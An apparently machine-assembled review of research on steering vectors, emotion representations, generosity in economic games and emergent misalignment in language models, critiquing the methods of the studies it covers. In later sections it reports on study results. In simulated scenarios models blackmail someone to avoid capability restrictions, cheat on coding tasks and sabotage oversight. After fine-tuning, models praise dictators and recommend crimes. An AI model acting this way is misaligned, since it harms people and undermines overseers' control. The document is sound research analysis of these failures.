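Removing a direction gave a different result from adding it. When Jisun removed the interpretations direction from every layer of Gemma, the score for understanding fell from 0.31 to 0.11, while emotional scores stayed near their maximum. The replies also became about a third shorter, but the drop in understanding remained after adjustment for length. The direction may therefore matter for empathic wording that expresses understanding but not for emotional wording, although the effect appeared in only one of the three models.

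*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes an experiment by Gilg and coworkers in which steering a Gemma model along a "preference" direction changed which tasks it chose. But removing the direction left its ordinary choices almost unchanged, so the model doesn't seem to depend on the direction to make them.

Some steering methods directly target wording. *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) describes a vector built by contrasting supportive phrases, such as "I'm here to listen", with dismissive ones. The researchers chose how strongly to apply the vector by measuring positive sentiment in the replies. A cheerful reply to someone describing a dangerous situation could score well on that measure.

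### Better belief attribution and more emotional activity

Steering can also target perspective-taking. In Chulo and Joshi's experiment, it raised accuracy on false-belief stories from 32.5% to 46.7%. They made the steering vector from right and wrong answers to 752 stories from the same collection as the test.

The model had only two answers to choose from, so guessing would have been right half the time, and both scores are below that. Without steering, the model seems to have favored the answer that matched reality. A vector that only weakened this preference would move accuracy toward 50% without improving the model's grasp of beliefs. Steering corrected 217 answers, but the net gain was 142, so it must also have made 75 correct answers wrong. The test included no stories in which the character's belief was true. If steering made the model worse at those, it would have changed which answer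 the model favored rather than improved its perspective-taking.

Chulo and Joshi also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to recognize 45 kinds of mental activity, such as perceiving emotions or questioning an assumption. With steering, the probe for perceiving emotions was active in an average of 1.73 more of the 11 layers they examined, and the probe for questioning in 1.24 fewer. *Decomposing Theory of Mind* concludes that steering made the answers more accurate by increasing emotional processing.

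The data show only that both changed when the researchers steered the model. Some of the change in the probes may follow from simple arithmetic. If a probe reads the activations **h** along a direction **w**, adding a steering vector **u** at strength α changes its reading to

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{u}) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{u}$$

The reading rises whenever **w** and **u** point partly the same way, whether or not the model uses that information to answer. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that adding emotion vectors increased the activation of the target emotion in all nine models tested, but the same problem limits what can be concluded from this result.

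The timing doesn't support mediation either. The researchers took readings after giving the model the right answer and after giving it the wrong one. The probe for perceiving emotions was more active under steering in both cases, so the increase was not specific to correct answers.

To test for mediation, researchers would have to steer the model while holding the emotion-related activations at their unsteered values. If accuracy then rose by 4 points instead of 14, about 10 points of the improvement would depend on those activations. Researchers could also amplify the emotional directions alone and see whether accuracy rose. Even a positive result would help explain how the model works out what characters believe, but would not show that it cared more about them.

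### Emotion concepts that change conduct

In 2026, Sofroniew and coworkers at Anthropic looked for representations of emotions in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. As Williams explains, they made a vector for each of 171 emotions by contrasting short stories about characters who felt it with stories about the other emotions. These vectors responded to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional words. According to Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, the model's representation of fear grew stronger as the reported dose of Tylenol rose to unsafe levels.

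The researchers then steered the model with some of the vectors and measured what it did. In one simulated scenario, an early, unreleased version of the model could threaten to reveal an extramarital affair to stop someone from restricting its capabilities. The table combines results reported by Williams, by Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, and in The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*

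| Change to the activations | Change in conduct |
|---|---|
| More "desperate", less "calm" | Blackmail rose from 22% to 72% |
| Less "desperate", more "calm" | Blackmail fell to 0% |
| More "desperate" | More cheating on programming tasks |
| More "happy" or more "sad" | Less blackmail |
| More "happy", "loving" or "calm" | More agreement with inaccurate statements |

These results go further than the empathy scores, because blackmail would harm someone if the scenario were real. But they don't show that the researchers found what makes the model considerate. Williams points out that the "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant. The vectors came from stories, where desperate characters often do reckless things, so amplifying "desperate" may make the model act as such a character would without changing how much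 weight it gives to the victim's interests.

Goldenberg and Gross doubt that the vectors are emotions. In people, they argue, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, whereas these vectors only influence what the model writes, as any other part of the context would. They think the researchers found representations of what emotion words mean. Their objection doesn't cast doubt on the measured effects, since a representation of desperation could raise the rate of blackmail without functioning as an emotion.

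The vectors also aren't specific to the model's own character. Williams reports that Claude has one set of representations for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other speaker's, and uses the same two sets whether the speaker is Claude, a user or someone in a story. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that the vectors for the current speaker overlap with those taken from third-person stories. Tracking who is frightened is perspective-taking. To test whether it also motivates help, researchers could amplify the representation of the other speaker's fear and see whether the model abandons a task to assist that speaker.

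The result for the "loving" vector shows the difference between warmth and care most clearly. Amplifying this vector made the model more likely to agree with things that were wrong. If it had amplified a motivation to benefit the user, it should have made the model more willing to correct harmful mistakes. For example, someone who plans to stop taking a medicine they need is better off if the model objects than if it approves affectionately.

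## Steering generosity in economic games

Economic games come closer to measuring care than the wording of a reply does, because a reply can sound kind whatever the decision, while a decision about money has to favor someone. In the dictator game, where the recipient has no say and can't return anything, economists usually interpret giving as generosity. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes another possible motive, discomfort with breaking a social norm of splitting equally.

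A language model gives up nothing in this game because it has no money and giving takes it no more effort than keeping. The squeezing task, in which people with vmPFC damage did less for a stranger, required physical effort. The amount the model gives is only its answer to a question about dividing money, but it is still more informative than a sympathetic phrase, because the same model might one day control a real budget, and the number would then determine who gets paid.

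### Features that separate generous from selfish prompts

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for sparse autoencoder features that affect how much Llama 3.1 8B gives. They told the model it was paired with another player and asked how much of $100 to give away. One prompt called the model "a generous decision maker", another "a selfish decision maker", and a third just "a decision maker". They measured giving as the probability-weighted average of the valid amounts among the model's ten most likely next tokens.

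The model gave 49.1% with the generous prompt, 22.1% with the selfish one and 46.4% with the neutral one. People give about 28% on average. Compared with the neutral prompt, the selfish prompt lowered giving by 24 percentage points and the generous prompt raised it by less than three, so most of the difference between the two comes from the selfish prompt.

To find the features, the researchers subtracted the activations at the last token of the selfish prompt from those at the last token of the generous prompt, then measured how far this difference pointed along each feature's direction. They repeated this with eight more pairs of prompts, which varied the sum, the wording and the adjectives, and kept only features for which the result had the same sign every time. The top 2,048 make up 0.024% of all the features in the model's 32 layers. This figure overstates how precisely the features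 are localized, because most features are inactive on any given prompt and the share of active features must be larger. The selected features are also spread over many layers, with the most around layer 20.

The researchers then used activation patching, keeping one prompt but replacing the values of chosen features with their values under the other prompt. The most influential group contained 328 features that were relatively more active on reasoning problems, such as arithmetic, than on simpler judgments, such as whether a film review is positive. With the generous prompt, switching these features to their values under the selfish prompt lowered giving by 10.3 points, or 38% of the gap between the prompts. Switching 328 other features from the 2,048, a demanding control because they had also passed the selection, lowered it by only 0.6 points.

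Finally, the researchers combined 655 of the features into a steering vector for each layer and added these vectors while the model answered neutral prompts. Steering changed the model's choices in several games. In a trust game, the model sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with the vectors added and 2.8% with them subtracted.

### Generosity, fairness or larger numbers

Zhang and colleagues recorded the features at the end of prompts that contained the word "generous" or "selfish", so the features may represent the instruction rather than a tendency to be generous. The steering results don't settle this, because adding a representation of the instruction to the model's activations could have much the same effect as giving the instruction, even when the prompt is neutral and contains neither word. Removing the features under the neutral prompt would be a better test. If the model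 still gave about 46%, its ordinary giving would not depend on them.

Another way to reduce this problem is to find the direction outside the game. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derived directions for traits such as self-interest and concern for social welfare from separate open-ended scenarios, then tested them on 240 ways of dividing money. Such a direction can't encode an instruction about the game, but it may still encode a general instruction to act selfishly or kindly.

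The results for different games raise a further doubt about Zhang and colleagues' vectors. In a public goods game, players contribute to a shared pot that benefits everyone. In this version of the ultimatum game, the proposer offers a split and the responder names the lowest offer they will accept. The table compares the effect of adding the vectors with the effect expected from greater generosity.

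| Game and role | Number the model gives | Prediction if more generous | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Amount given | Higher | Higher |
| Trust, investor | Amount sent | Higher | Higher |
| Public goods | Contribution | Higher | Higher |
| Ultimatum, proposer | Offer | Higher | Higher |
| Ultimatum, responder | Lowest acceptable offer | Lower | Higher |

A generous responder would accept a small share rather than leave the other player with nothing, but the steered model demanded more. Fairness explains this better than generosity, since someone who believes in equal splits will both offer more and insist on more. The vectors may also just make the model choose larger numbers, a simpler explanation that fits every row.

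The features give some support to both explanations. Many of them raise the probability of words such as "zero" and "minimal", or "split" and "50". Patching such features changed giving substantially, whereas patching features that promote emotional words such as "sad" and "fun" had little effect. A feature that promotes "0" could lower giving just by making the model more likely to write 0.

As a check, Zhang and colleagues applied the vectors to three reasoning puzzles with numerical answers, and the answers hardly changed. But each puzzle has one right answer, and a model confident of it would be hard to push toward another number. A better check would be to ask the model how much it would keep. All nine pairs of prompts used to find the features asked for the other player's amount, so a larger number was always more generous. If the vectors represent generosity, adding them should lower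 the amount the model keeps.

The unsteered choices don't look much like concern for the other player either. The model gave away 46.4% in the dictator game but sent only 16.4% in the trust game, where the other player would have received three dollars for every dollar sent. It may have learned that people who "divide" money usually split it evenly.

### A model's own altruism and its expectations of others

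Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, made separate vectors for a model's own altruism and for its expectations of other people's altruism. This is the closest research on models has come to separating care from perspective-taking. Their model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave only $15 of $100 in the dictator game without steering.

To build the first vector, Sun and Zhang had the model answer 50 moral dilemmas under instructions that encouraged either self-sacrifice or self-interest. GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers for altruism, and they kept the pairs whose answers clearly differed. The vector is the average difference in activations between the altruistic and the selfish answers. For the second vector, the instructions told the model to expect other people to be generous or selfish.

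Adding the altruism vector at layer 20 with a strength of 3 raised giving in the dictator game from $15 to $55. The vector came from written answers to dilemmas, so this result is better evidence of a general tendency than it would be if the vector had come from the game's own prompts. The model gave away more than half, which a norm of splitting equally can't explain. The steered model also made higher offers in an ultimatum game, cooperated more often in a prisoner's dilemma, and gave more in an apology game, where it decided how much to pay someone it had caused to lose $100.

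The researchers then reversed the roles. In the dictator game, for instance, the model predicted how much the other player would give it. Across the six games, the expectations vector changed these predictions more than the altruism vector did, and more consistently in the intended direction. Sun and Zhang conclude that the model's representations of "I am altruistic" and "other agents are altruistic" are partly separate. They plot the difference without giving an effect size, and they don't report the angle between the two vectors.

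This is only half of a double dissociation. The other half would require the altruism vector to change the model's own giving more than the expectations vector does, but the published comparison covers only predictions. The result could also reflect how the researchers made the vectors. One came from text about what to do and the other from text about what people will do, so each may work best on questions that resemble its source.

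Expecting generosity also differs from understanding people, since someone who thinks everyone is kind will be wrong about a swindler. The expectations vector made the model more or less optimistic, but the experiment didn't measure whether its predictions became more accurate. To test perspective-taking, researchers could give the model records of several players, some fair and some exploitative, and check whether steering makes it worse at predicting what each will do next.

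Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, used records like these and found that models can make similar predictions but different choices. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents that described AI chatbot users as either mostly helping others ("prosocial" models) or mostly exploiting them ("antisocial" models). The models then played a trust game with $10. When the other player was an AI user with a record of ten fair exchanges, both groups predicted they would get about $15 back if they sent all $10. But the prosocial models sent about $8.60 and the antisocial models only $3.70.

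Lower care doesn't explain this gap well, because even a purely selfish player who expected $15 back would send the full $10. Kumar and colleagues also ran a version in which a random device decided how much came back, while the rest still went to the other participant. With the same fair record, the antisocial models sent $9.00 and the prosocial ones $8.90. If the antisocial models had placed less value on the other participant's welfare, they should have sent less in this version too. The original gap seems to reflect distrust of the person deciding how much to return, which did not show up in the antisocial models' forecasts.

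### Forgiving words and unforgiving choices

Steering sometimes made Sun and Zhang's models kinder in their words more than in their choices. In the apology game, increasing the strength of the altruism vector from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism ratings that GPT-4.1-mini gave the replies, but raised the payment by only 50%.

The gap was wider for a third vector, forgiveness. In one trust game, where the other player had previously kept everything, stronger steering raised the rated forgiveness of the model's replies, but the model sent less money. It wrote about "rebuilding confidence" and proposed a cautious transfer of around $30. Without steering, it was more likely to sympathize with the other player's difficulties and to point out what it might gain by investing. The model's choices also became less forgiving in a game about paying to punish someone and in one about choosing a partner.

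GPT-4.1-mini had also selected the examples that Sun and Zhang used to make the vectors. The vectors may therefore capture the kind of language that GPT-4.1-mini rates as forgiving. The same problem could affect experiments on empathic wording.

### Removing what two vectors share

If the vectors for altruism and expectations overlap, steering with one will also move the activations along the other. Ma (2025), in *Computational Basis of LLM’s Decision Making in Social Simulation*, describes a way to remove such overlap. Ma gave Llama 3.1 8B a male or female persona and an age, and had it play a dictator game. The difference in average activations between female and male personas is a gender vector **g**, and the difference between two ages is an age vector **a**. The part of **g** that does not overlap with **a** is

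$$\mathbf{g}_{\perp} = \mathbf{g} - \frac{\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{a}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|^2}\,\mathbf{a}$$

Suppose **g** is (3, 1) and **a** is (1, 1). Their dot product is 3 + 1 = 4, and the squared length of **a** is 2, so the formula subtracts (4/2)**a** = (2, 2). The remainder, (1, −1), is perpendicular to **a**, so adding it to the activations doesn't move them along the age vector.

However, to target the decision itself, Ma projected this remainder onto a "decision vector" **d** before steering. This vector is the difference in activations between giving $10 and giving nothing. If **d** is (2, 0), the remainder (1, −1) projects to (1, 0), which overlaps with the age vector again. Projecting any vector onto **d** gives a multiple of **d**, so the "gender" and "age" manipulations would push the model along the same line, differing only in strength and sign.

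The results are consistent with this problem. Ma tried pushes of 61 strengths at each of 31 layers and tested, for each combination, whether female personas were more likely than male ones to give something. The difference was significant in 320 of the 1,891 cases (17%). In 315 of these, female personas gave more often, even though many of the pushes were meant to reduce the influence of a female persona. The strength of the push was almost uncorrelated with the size of the difference.

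Without steering, female personas already gave slightly more often, though not significantly (p = 0.26). By a rough calculation, if that difference is real, repeating the unsteered experiment would produce a significant result about a fifth of the time, nearly always in the same direction. Ma's results therefore provide little evidence that steering changed the influence of gender. The effects of the other variables did not change significantly in 284 of the 320 cases, but one would expect the same if steering had done very little.

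Researchers could still subtract the expectations component from Sun and Zhang's altruism vector and steer with the remainder. If this made the model give more without changing its predictions about other players, it would strengthen the case that the model represents altruism and expectations separately.

### Why a large push can mislead

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether emotion representations explained why the prosocial models sent more money. Other researchers had used these representations to change how often a model committed blackmail. Across the test questions, the prosocial models sent an average of $5.74 and the antisocial models sent an average of $4.08. The two groups also differed along a direction that combined anger, disgust, fear and sadness and subtracted joy.

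The researchers measured pushes in units of this natural difference. Pushes of up to four units either way changed transfers by at most $0.13, or 8% of the $1.66 gap between the groups. So training had moved the models along this direction, but that movement explained little of the difference in their choices.

Much larger pushes did change how much the models sent. At about 80 units, the order reversed, and the antisocial models sent more than the prosocial ones. The largest pushes changed average transfers by at most $1.31 in the antisocial models and $1.25 in the prosocial ones. The same push must therefore have raised transfers in the antisocial models and lowered them in the prosocial models, whereas a direction that controlled generosity would have moved both groups the same way.

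Steering strongly along a direction can change behavior in at least two ways that tell us little about what the direction normally does. One is by multiplying a tiny effect. If four units of steering change transfers by $0.13, 80 units would change them by $2.60 at the same rate, even though the direction normally has little effect on them.

The other is by activating a part of the model that is usually silent. Suppose a later part of the model responds to the position *x* along a direction according to

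$$y = \max(0,\; x - 10)$$

If *x* normally lies between −2 and 2, then *y* is zero and the direction has no effect through *y*. Adding 3 to *x* leaves *y* at zero, but adding 20 raises *y* to between 8 and 12. The researcher then sees a strong effect from a mechanism that the model never uses on ordinary text.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives a real example of such a dormant pathway, from work by Makelov and coworkers. Replacing the activations along one direction in a component reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, but replacing the whole component's activations, including that direction, did not reduce it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows in constructed examples that a hidden pathway can produce the behavior researchers predicted, and so seem to confirm their theory. *Understanding Unreliability of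 Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that stronger steering is more likely to alter unrelated features that overlap with the chosen direction.

Even when steering produces the right behavior, it may do so through unusual changes to the model's activations. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared steering with directly editing the part of the activations where a model stored an intermediate result. Steering produced the intended next step 64% of the time, compared with 80% for direct editing. But it changed the activations by more than twice as much, and mostly in other directions (the median cosine between the two changes was 0.25).

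These problems affect the experiments on giving to different degrees. Sun and Zhang measured steering strength in units of the average difference between altruistic and selfish answers, so raising giving to $55 took a push three times that size. Steering away from altruism slightly lowered offers at strengths down to −2, but stronger pushes raised them again in the dictator and ultimatum games. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the opposite of altruism inside the model. The stronger pushes may also have disrupted the model, since at extreme strengths its reasoning stopped matching its choices and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

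Zhang and colleagues' steering seems more moderate within each layer, where the vector was no larger than the difference between the two prompts in the selected features. But they steered up to 30 layers at once, and each layer passes its altered activations to the next, so the changes can add up. Kumar and colleagues found that steering just three layers moved the activations about 1.9 times as far as the nominal strength implied. Activation patching avoids this accumulation by setting the features to the values they had under the other prompt. The 10-point drop in giving from patching is therefore better evidence of how the model normally decides than the larger changes from steering in the trust game.

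## Narrow training that changes a model's conduct broadly

Fine-tuning is a short round of further training on chosen examples. Unlike steering, which changes a model's behavior only while researchers apply it, fine-tuning changes the model itself, sometimes in ways the examples don't cover. In 2025 Jan Betley and coworkers fine-tuned GPT-4o and other language models to answer programming requests with insecure code. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. One explanation is that a model's considerate behavior depends on a single internal control, which the training moved. Another is that the training made the model act as a different character.

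### Insecure code and harmful answers

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes Betley's training set as 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the trained models praised dictators and recommended crimes. How often the models gave misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. The rate was 20% on eight questions that the researchers had selected and 6% on 48 questions registered in advance.

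In a control, the users in the training examples asked for the same insecure code as material for a security course. Models trained on this version showed little of the broad misconduct. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on secure code did not produce it either. Since the code in the two insecure versions was nearly identical, learning to write it can't be the whole cause. In the control, the assistant gave users the flawed code they had asked for, whereas in the original examples it harmed users by slipping flaws into ordinary code.

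Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the effect extends beyond code. They trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set of wrong advice produced broad misconduct, while correct advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation.

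The teaching control has not always replicated. When Nadaf trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, on Betley's data, it gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after ordinary insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after the teaching version. Training on secure code sometimes lowers alignment somewhat too. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had GPT-4o rate four models' answers for alignment from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1 scored 93 before this training, 42 after insecure code and 94 after secure code, while Qwen3 scored 93, 61 and 82. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports that the effect is sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

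### Features and directions in misaligned models

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after training on bad advice, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misconduct. Amplifying any of the ten made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing them reduced misconduct in the fine-tuned models.

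The researchers called the strongest feature "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, and amplifying it makes GPT-4o answer like a comic villain. Several other features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. A model can therefore give harmful answers by imitating sarcasm as well as malice, and a grader that counts harmful answers may not distinguish the two.

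Soligo and coworkers looked for a single direction instead. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), they made Qwen2.5-14B misaligned with nine very small add-ons to its weights, then computed a difference-of-means vector from the misaligned model. Adding the vector to the original model caused up to 50% of its answers to be misaligned, and ablating it from the fine-tuned model removed the misalignment.

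Training on different kinds of bad advice seems to move a model in much the same direction. Nadaf compared versions of the same Qwen model that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. The three scored 0.90 on an index of how much their activations had shifted in the same direction, compared with 0.11 for random changes to the model.

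Chen and coworkers introduced persona vectors in 2025, with a method that starts from a trait rather than from a misaligned model. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. An automated procedure then uses contrasting prompts to find the matching direction. Subtracting the vector suppresses the trait, even if fine-tuning introduced it by accident, and monitoring activations along the vector can reveal unwanted changes. Feng and coworkers made ten such vectors, one for each end of the five main personality traits, and found that they could add them together to control several traits at once. Researchers can therefore adjust several dimensions of a model's character, though one of them might still matter most for how it treats people.

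### What suppression does and what it costs

Nadaf's experiment gives the most detailed account of suppression because it started with a model that was not yet misaligned. Nadaf ran the model's own answers back through it twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. The answers were identical both times, so the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four areas, including code and sports, and the resulting directions overlapped far more than chance would predict. About 82% of what they shared lay outside the directions for writing style.

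Nadaf then removed these persona directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Other tests removed the directions after fine-tuning or added them to the original model.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning with random directions removed | 27.5% |
| Fine-tuning with persona directions removed | 0% |
| Persona directions removed only after fine-tuning | About a third fewer than with fine-tuning alone |
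| Persona directions added to the original model | Up to 45.4% |

Removing the directions after training helped much less than Soligo's ablation of a single direction in the same kind of model. Nadaf took the directions from the model before it learned to misbehave, while Soligo's team took theirs from a model that already misbehaved, so their direction could include whatever the training had added. If that explains the difference, the misconduct depends partly on structure that existed before the training and partly on something the training added.

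The random directions are a weaker control than they seem because they matched the persona directions in number but not in how much of the model's activity they carried. Removing the random directions may therefore have disturbed the model less. Removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training data, and its score for giving such advice fell from 0.90 to zero. Nadaf warns that this score and the rate of misaligned answers come from the same alignment ratings, so anything that improves the ratings generally will lower both.

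Another of Nadaf's experiments prevented fine-tuning from changing the model's weights along a related set of directions. This modestly reduced the model's preference for harmful answers, but it also made the model much worse at portraying a capable villain on request, which a novelist might need. Its score for this, on a logarithmic scale, fell from 9.31 to 3.50, while the same constraint on random directions left it at 9.56.

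Wang and colleagues used the strongest steering that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. That limit is lenient for a system that people rely on, and it doesn't show whether the coherent answers were still accurate.

The effect of steering can also depend on its direction and timing. Nadaf describes work by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misconduct from 24% to 51%. Their explanation is that training compensates for the steering, so the model learns to move further toward the bad persona. The result comes from one training run per condition. In two other models, removing the direction during training reduced misconduct.

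### One control or many characters

The shared direction is the best evidence that good conduct depends on a single control. If training on bad medical advice and training on bad financial advice both shift a model in the same direction, and reversing that shift improves its answers in general, then something inside the model affects many kinds of conduct at once.

However, the misconduct takes different forms. When Wang and colleagues amplified the toxic persona feature, GPT-4o recommended more illegal acts but did not get more facts wrong. Amplifying a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. A model trained to cheat on real programming tasks scored 0% on the main test of misalignment but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage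 oversight.

Misconduct also varies from one question to the next. Nadaf's misaligned model never gave harmful answers to some questions, but did so nearly half the time on others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) partly predicted this variation from the model's activations on each question before any narrow fine-tuning. A single control could still affect answers to some questions more than others, but it would then explain only part of what the model does.

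Costa and Vicente describe the persona selection account, in which a model learns from its original training text to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, a helpful assistant. A malicious or sarcastic character is more likely to write insecure code than a competent assistant is. On this account, fine-tuning on insecure code therefore moves the model toward such characters, and it takes on their other behavior too.

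A small calculation shows why the teaching control would matter on this account. Suppose the model has to infer whether a saboteur or an honest helper wrote the answers in its training data. After *n* examples, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{saboteur} \mid \text{examples})}{P(\text{helper} \mid \text{examples})} = \frac{P(\text{saboteur})}{P(\text{helper})} \times L^{n}$$

where *L* is how many times more likely a saboteur is than a helper to write each answer. If the odds start at 1 to 10,000 and *L* is 50, three examples multiply them by 125,000, which makes a saboteur 12.5 times as likely as a helper. When a teacher has asked for flawed code, a helper would write it too. *L* is then close to 1, and the odds hardly move. Fine-tuning does not literally perform this calculation, but it favors whatever makes the training text more probable, and acting as a saboteur makes unrequested security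 flaws much more probable.

Wang and colleagues rewarded reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, for giving incorrect answers. The models sometimes wrote that they were playing such a character, calling it a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT". *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) likewise concludes, from a case study that includes emergent misalignment, that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons acquired in the original training.

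Choosing a different character can't be the whole explanation. If it were, a misaligned model should play other characters as well as before. Costa and Vicente had models answer 30 questions about morality as each of 100 characters. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, 73% of its answers were at either end of the scale, compared with 19% before training and 48% after training on secure code. Across four models, repeated answers by the same character also became less consistent. Costa and Vicente conclude that the models had become worse at keeping characters distinct. Training on secure code also caused much of the inconsistency, so some of it comes from fine-tuning in general.

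This deterioration was not a general loss of ability. None of the four models did detectably worse on the knowledge test MMLU, and the misaligned GPT-4o looked up a number in a table 300 times without a mistake.

The evidence better supports the idea that narrow training changes which character a model plays than the idea that it adjusts a single control for care. The toxic persona feature responds to villains' words even in text that the model only reads, as one would expect if it represents a kind of speaker. Nadaf's persona directions come from telling the model who is speaking, not from any choice between its own interests and someone else's. Neither result shows that the directions contain a motivation to benefit people, or that suppressing them creates one. A model that only stopped sounding villainous would pass most of the existing tests, so researchers could instead push an ordinary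 model further away from the toxic persona and see whether it gives up more of its assigned goal to help someone.

### Whether good conduct spreads too

If one control governed good conduct, training a model to behave well in one situation should improve its behavior in others. Wang and colleagues found something like this when they retrained the misaligned GPT-4o. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar number of examples of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, even though its general conduct had largely recovered.

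*An Emergent Mirage* also found at first that a few good examples could erase misalignment, but the effect depended largely on differences in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. Wang's result may have a different cause, but the comparison shows that rapid recovery is weak evidence of a control for good conduct. Recovery may also be easier than improvement because the model already knows the helpful assistant character well.

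In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether training could make Anthropic's models behave better. Their main tests were fictional scenarios in which the model, acting on its own, could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI declined to do such things. They then tried answers that explained the ethical reasons for declining, and finally switched to data in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice.

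| Training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| AI declines | 30 million | 15% |
| AI declines and gives ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| AI declines and gives ethical reasons | About 85 million | 1% |
| AI advises a user facing a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The first result is surprising because the training scenarios closely resembled the test, yet thousands of examples of declining to misbehave removed less than a third of the misconduct. Adding reasons to the examples worked much better, but training on similar scenarios still did not reduce misconduct in separate audits that covered a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model trained this way, almost never committed blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in very different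 situations.

The training on advice generalized better. It used less than 1/28 as much text as the largest set of similar scenarios, and the resulting model did best on the audit's overall measure of misconduct. The researchers had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit the company's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, misconduct was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

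Training on documents about the constitution together with stories about admirable AIs also reduced blackmail, from 65% to 19% in one experiment, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its answers.

Several of the findings suggest that good conduct is tied to a character and a setting. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The company's earlier safety training, mostly on ordinary conversations, did not prevent misconduct when the model could use software tools. Conduct improved faster in later training when descriptions of tools were added to the training conversations, even though the tools were no use for the requests. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they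 themselves think. Kutasov and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models still did not fully identify with the Claude character.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training can simply turn up a single control.

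A more encouraging result comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents designed training to correct ten problems, such as deception and flattery, one at a time. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer conversations and in models up to 4.7 times larger. But a correction for deception that works on new tests of deception has spread less broadly than the effect Betley found, in which training on insecure code led models to praise dictators.

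The calculation about the saboteur suggests one reason why bad conduct might spread more easily. Declining to commit blackmail reveals little about a character, because both a kind assistant and a selfish one that expected to be caught would decline. *L* is then close to 1, so even thousands of examples do little to favor the kind assistant. Good ethical reasons are more informative, since a selfish character is less likely to give them. This would explain why adding reasons helped so much, but Kutasov and colleagues did not test it against the simpler explanation that the answers with reasons were just better examples to learn from.
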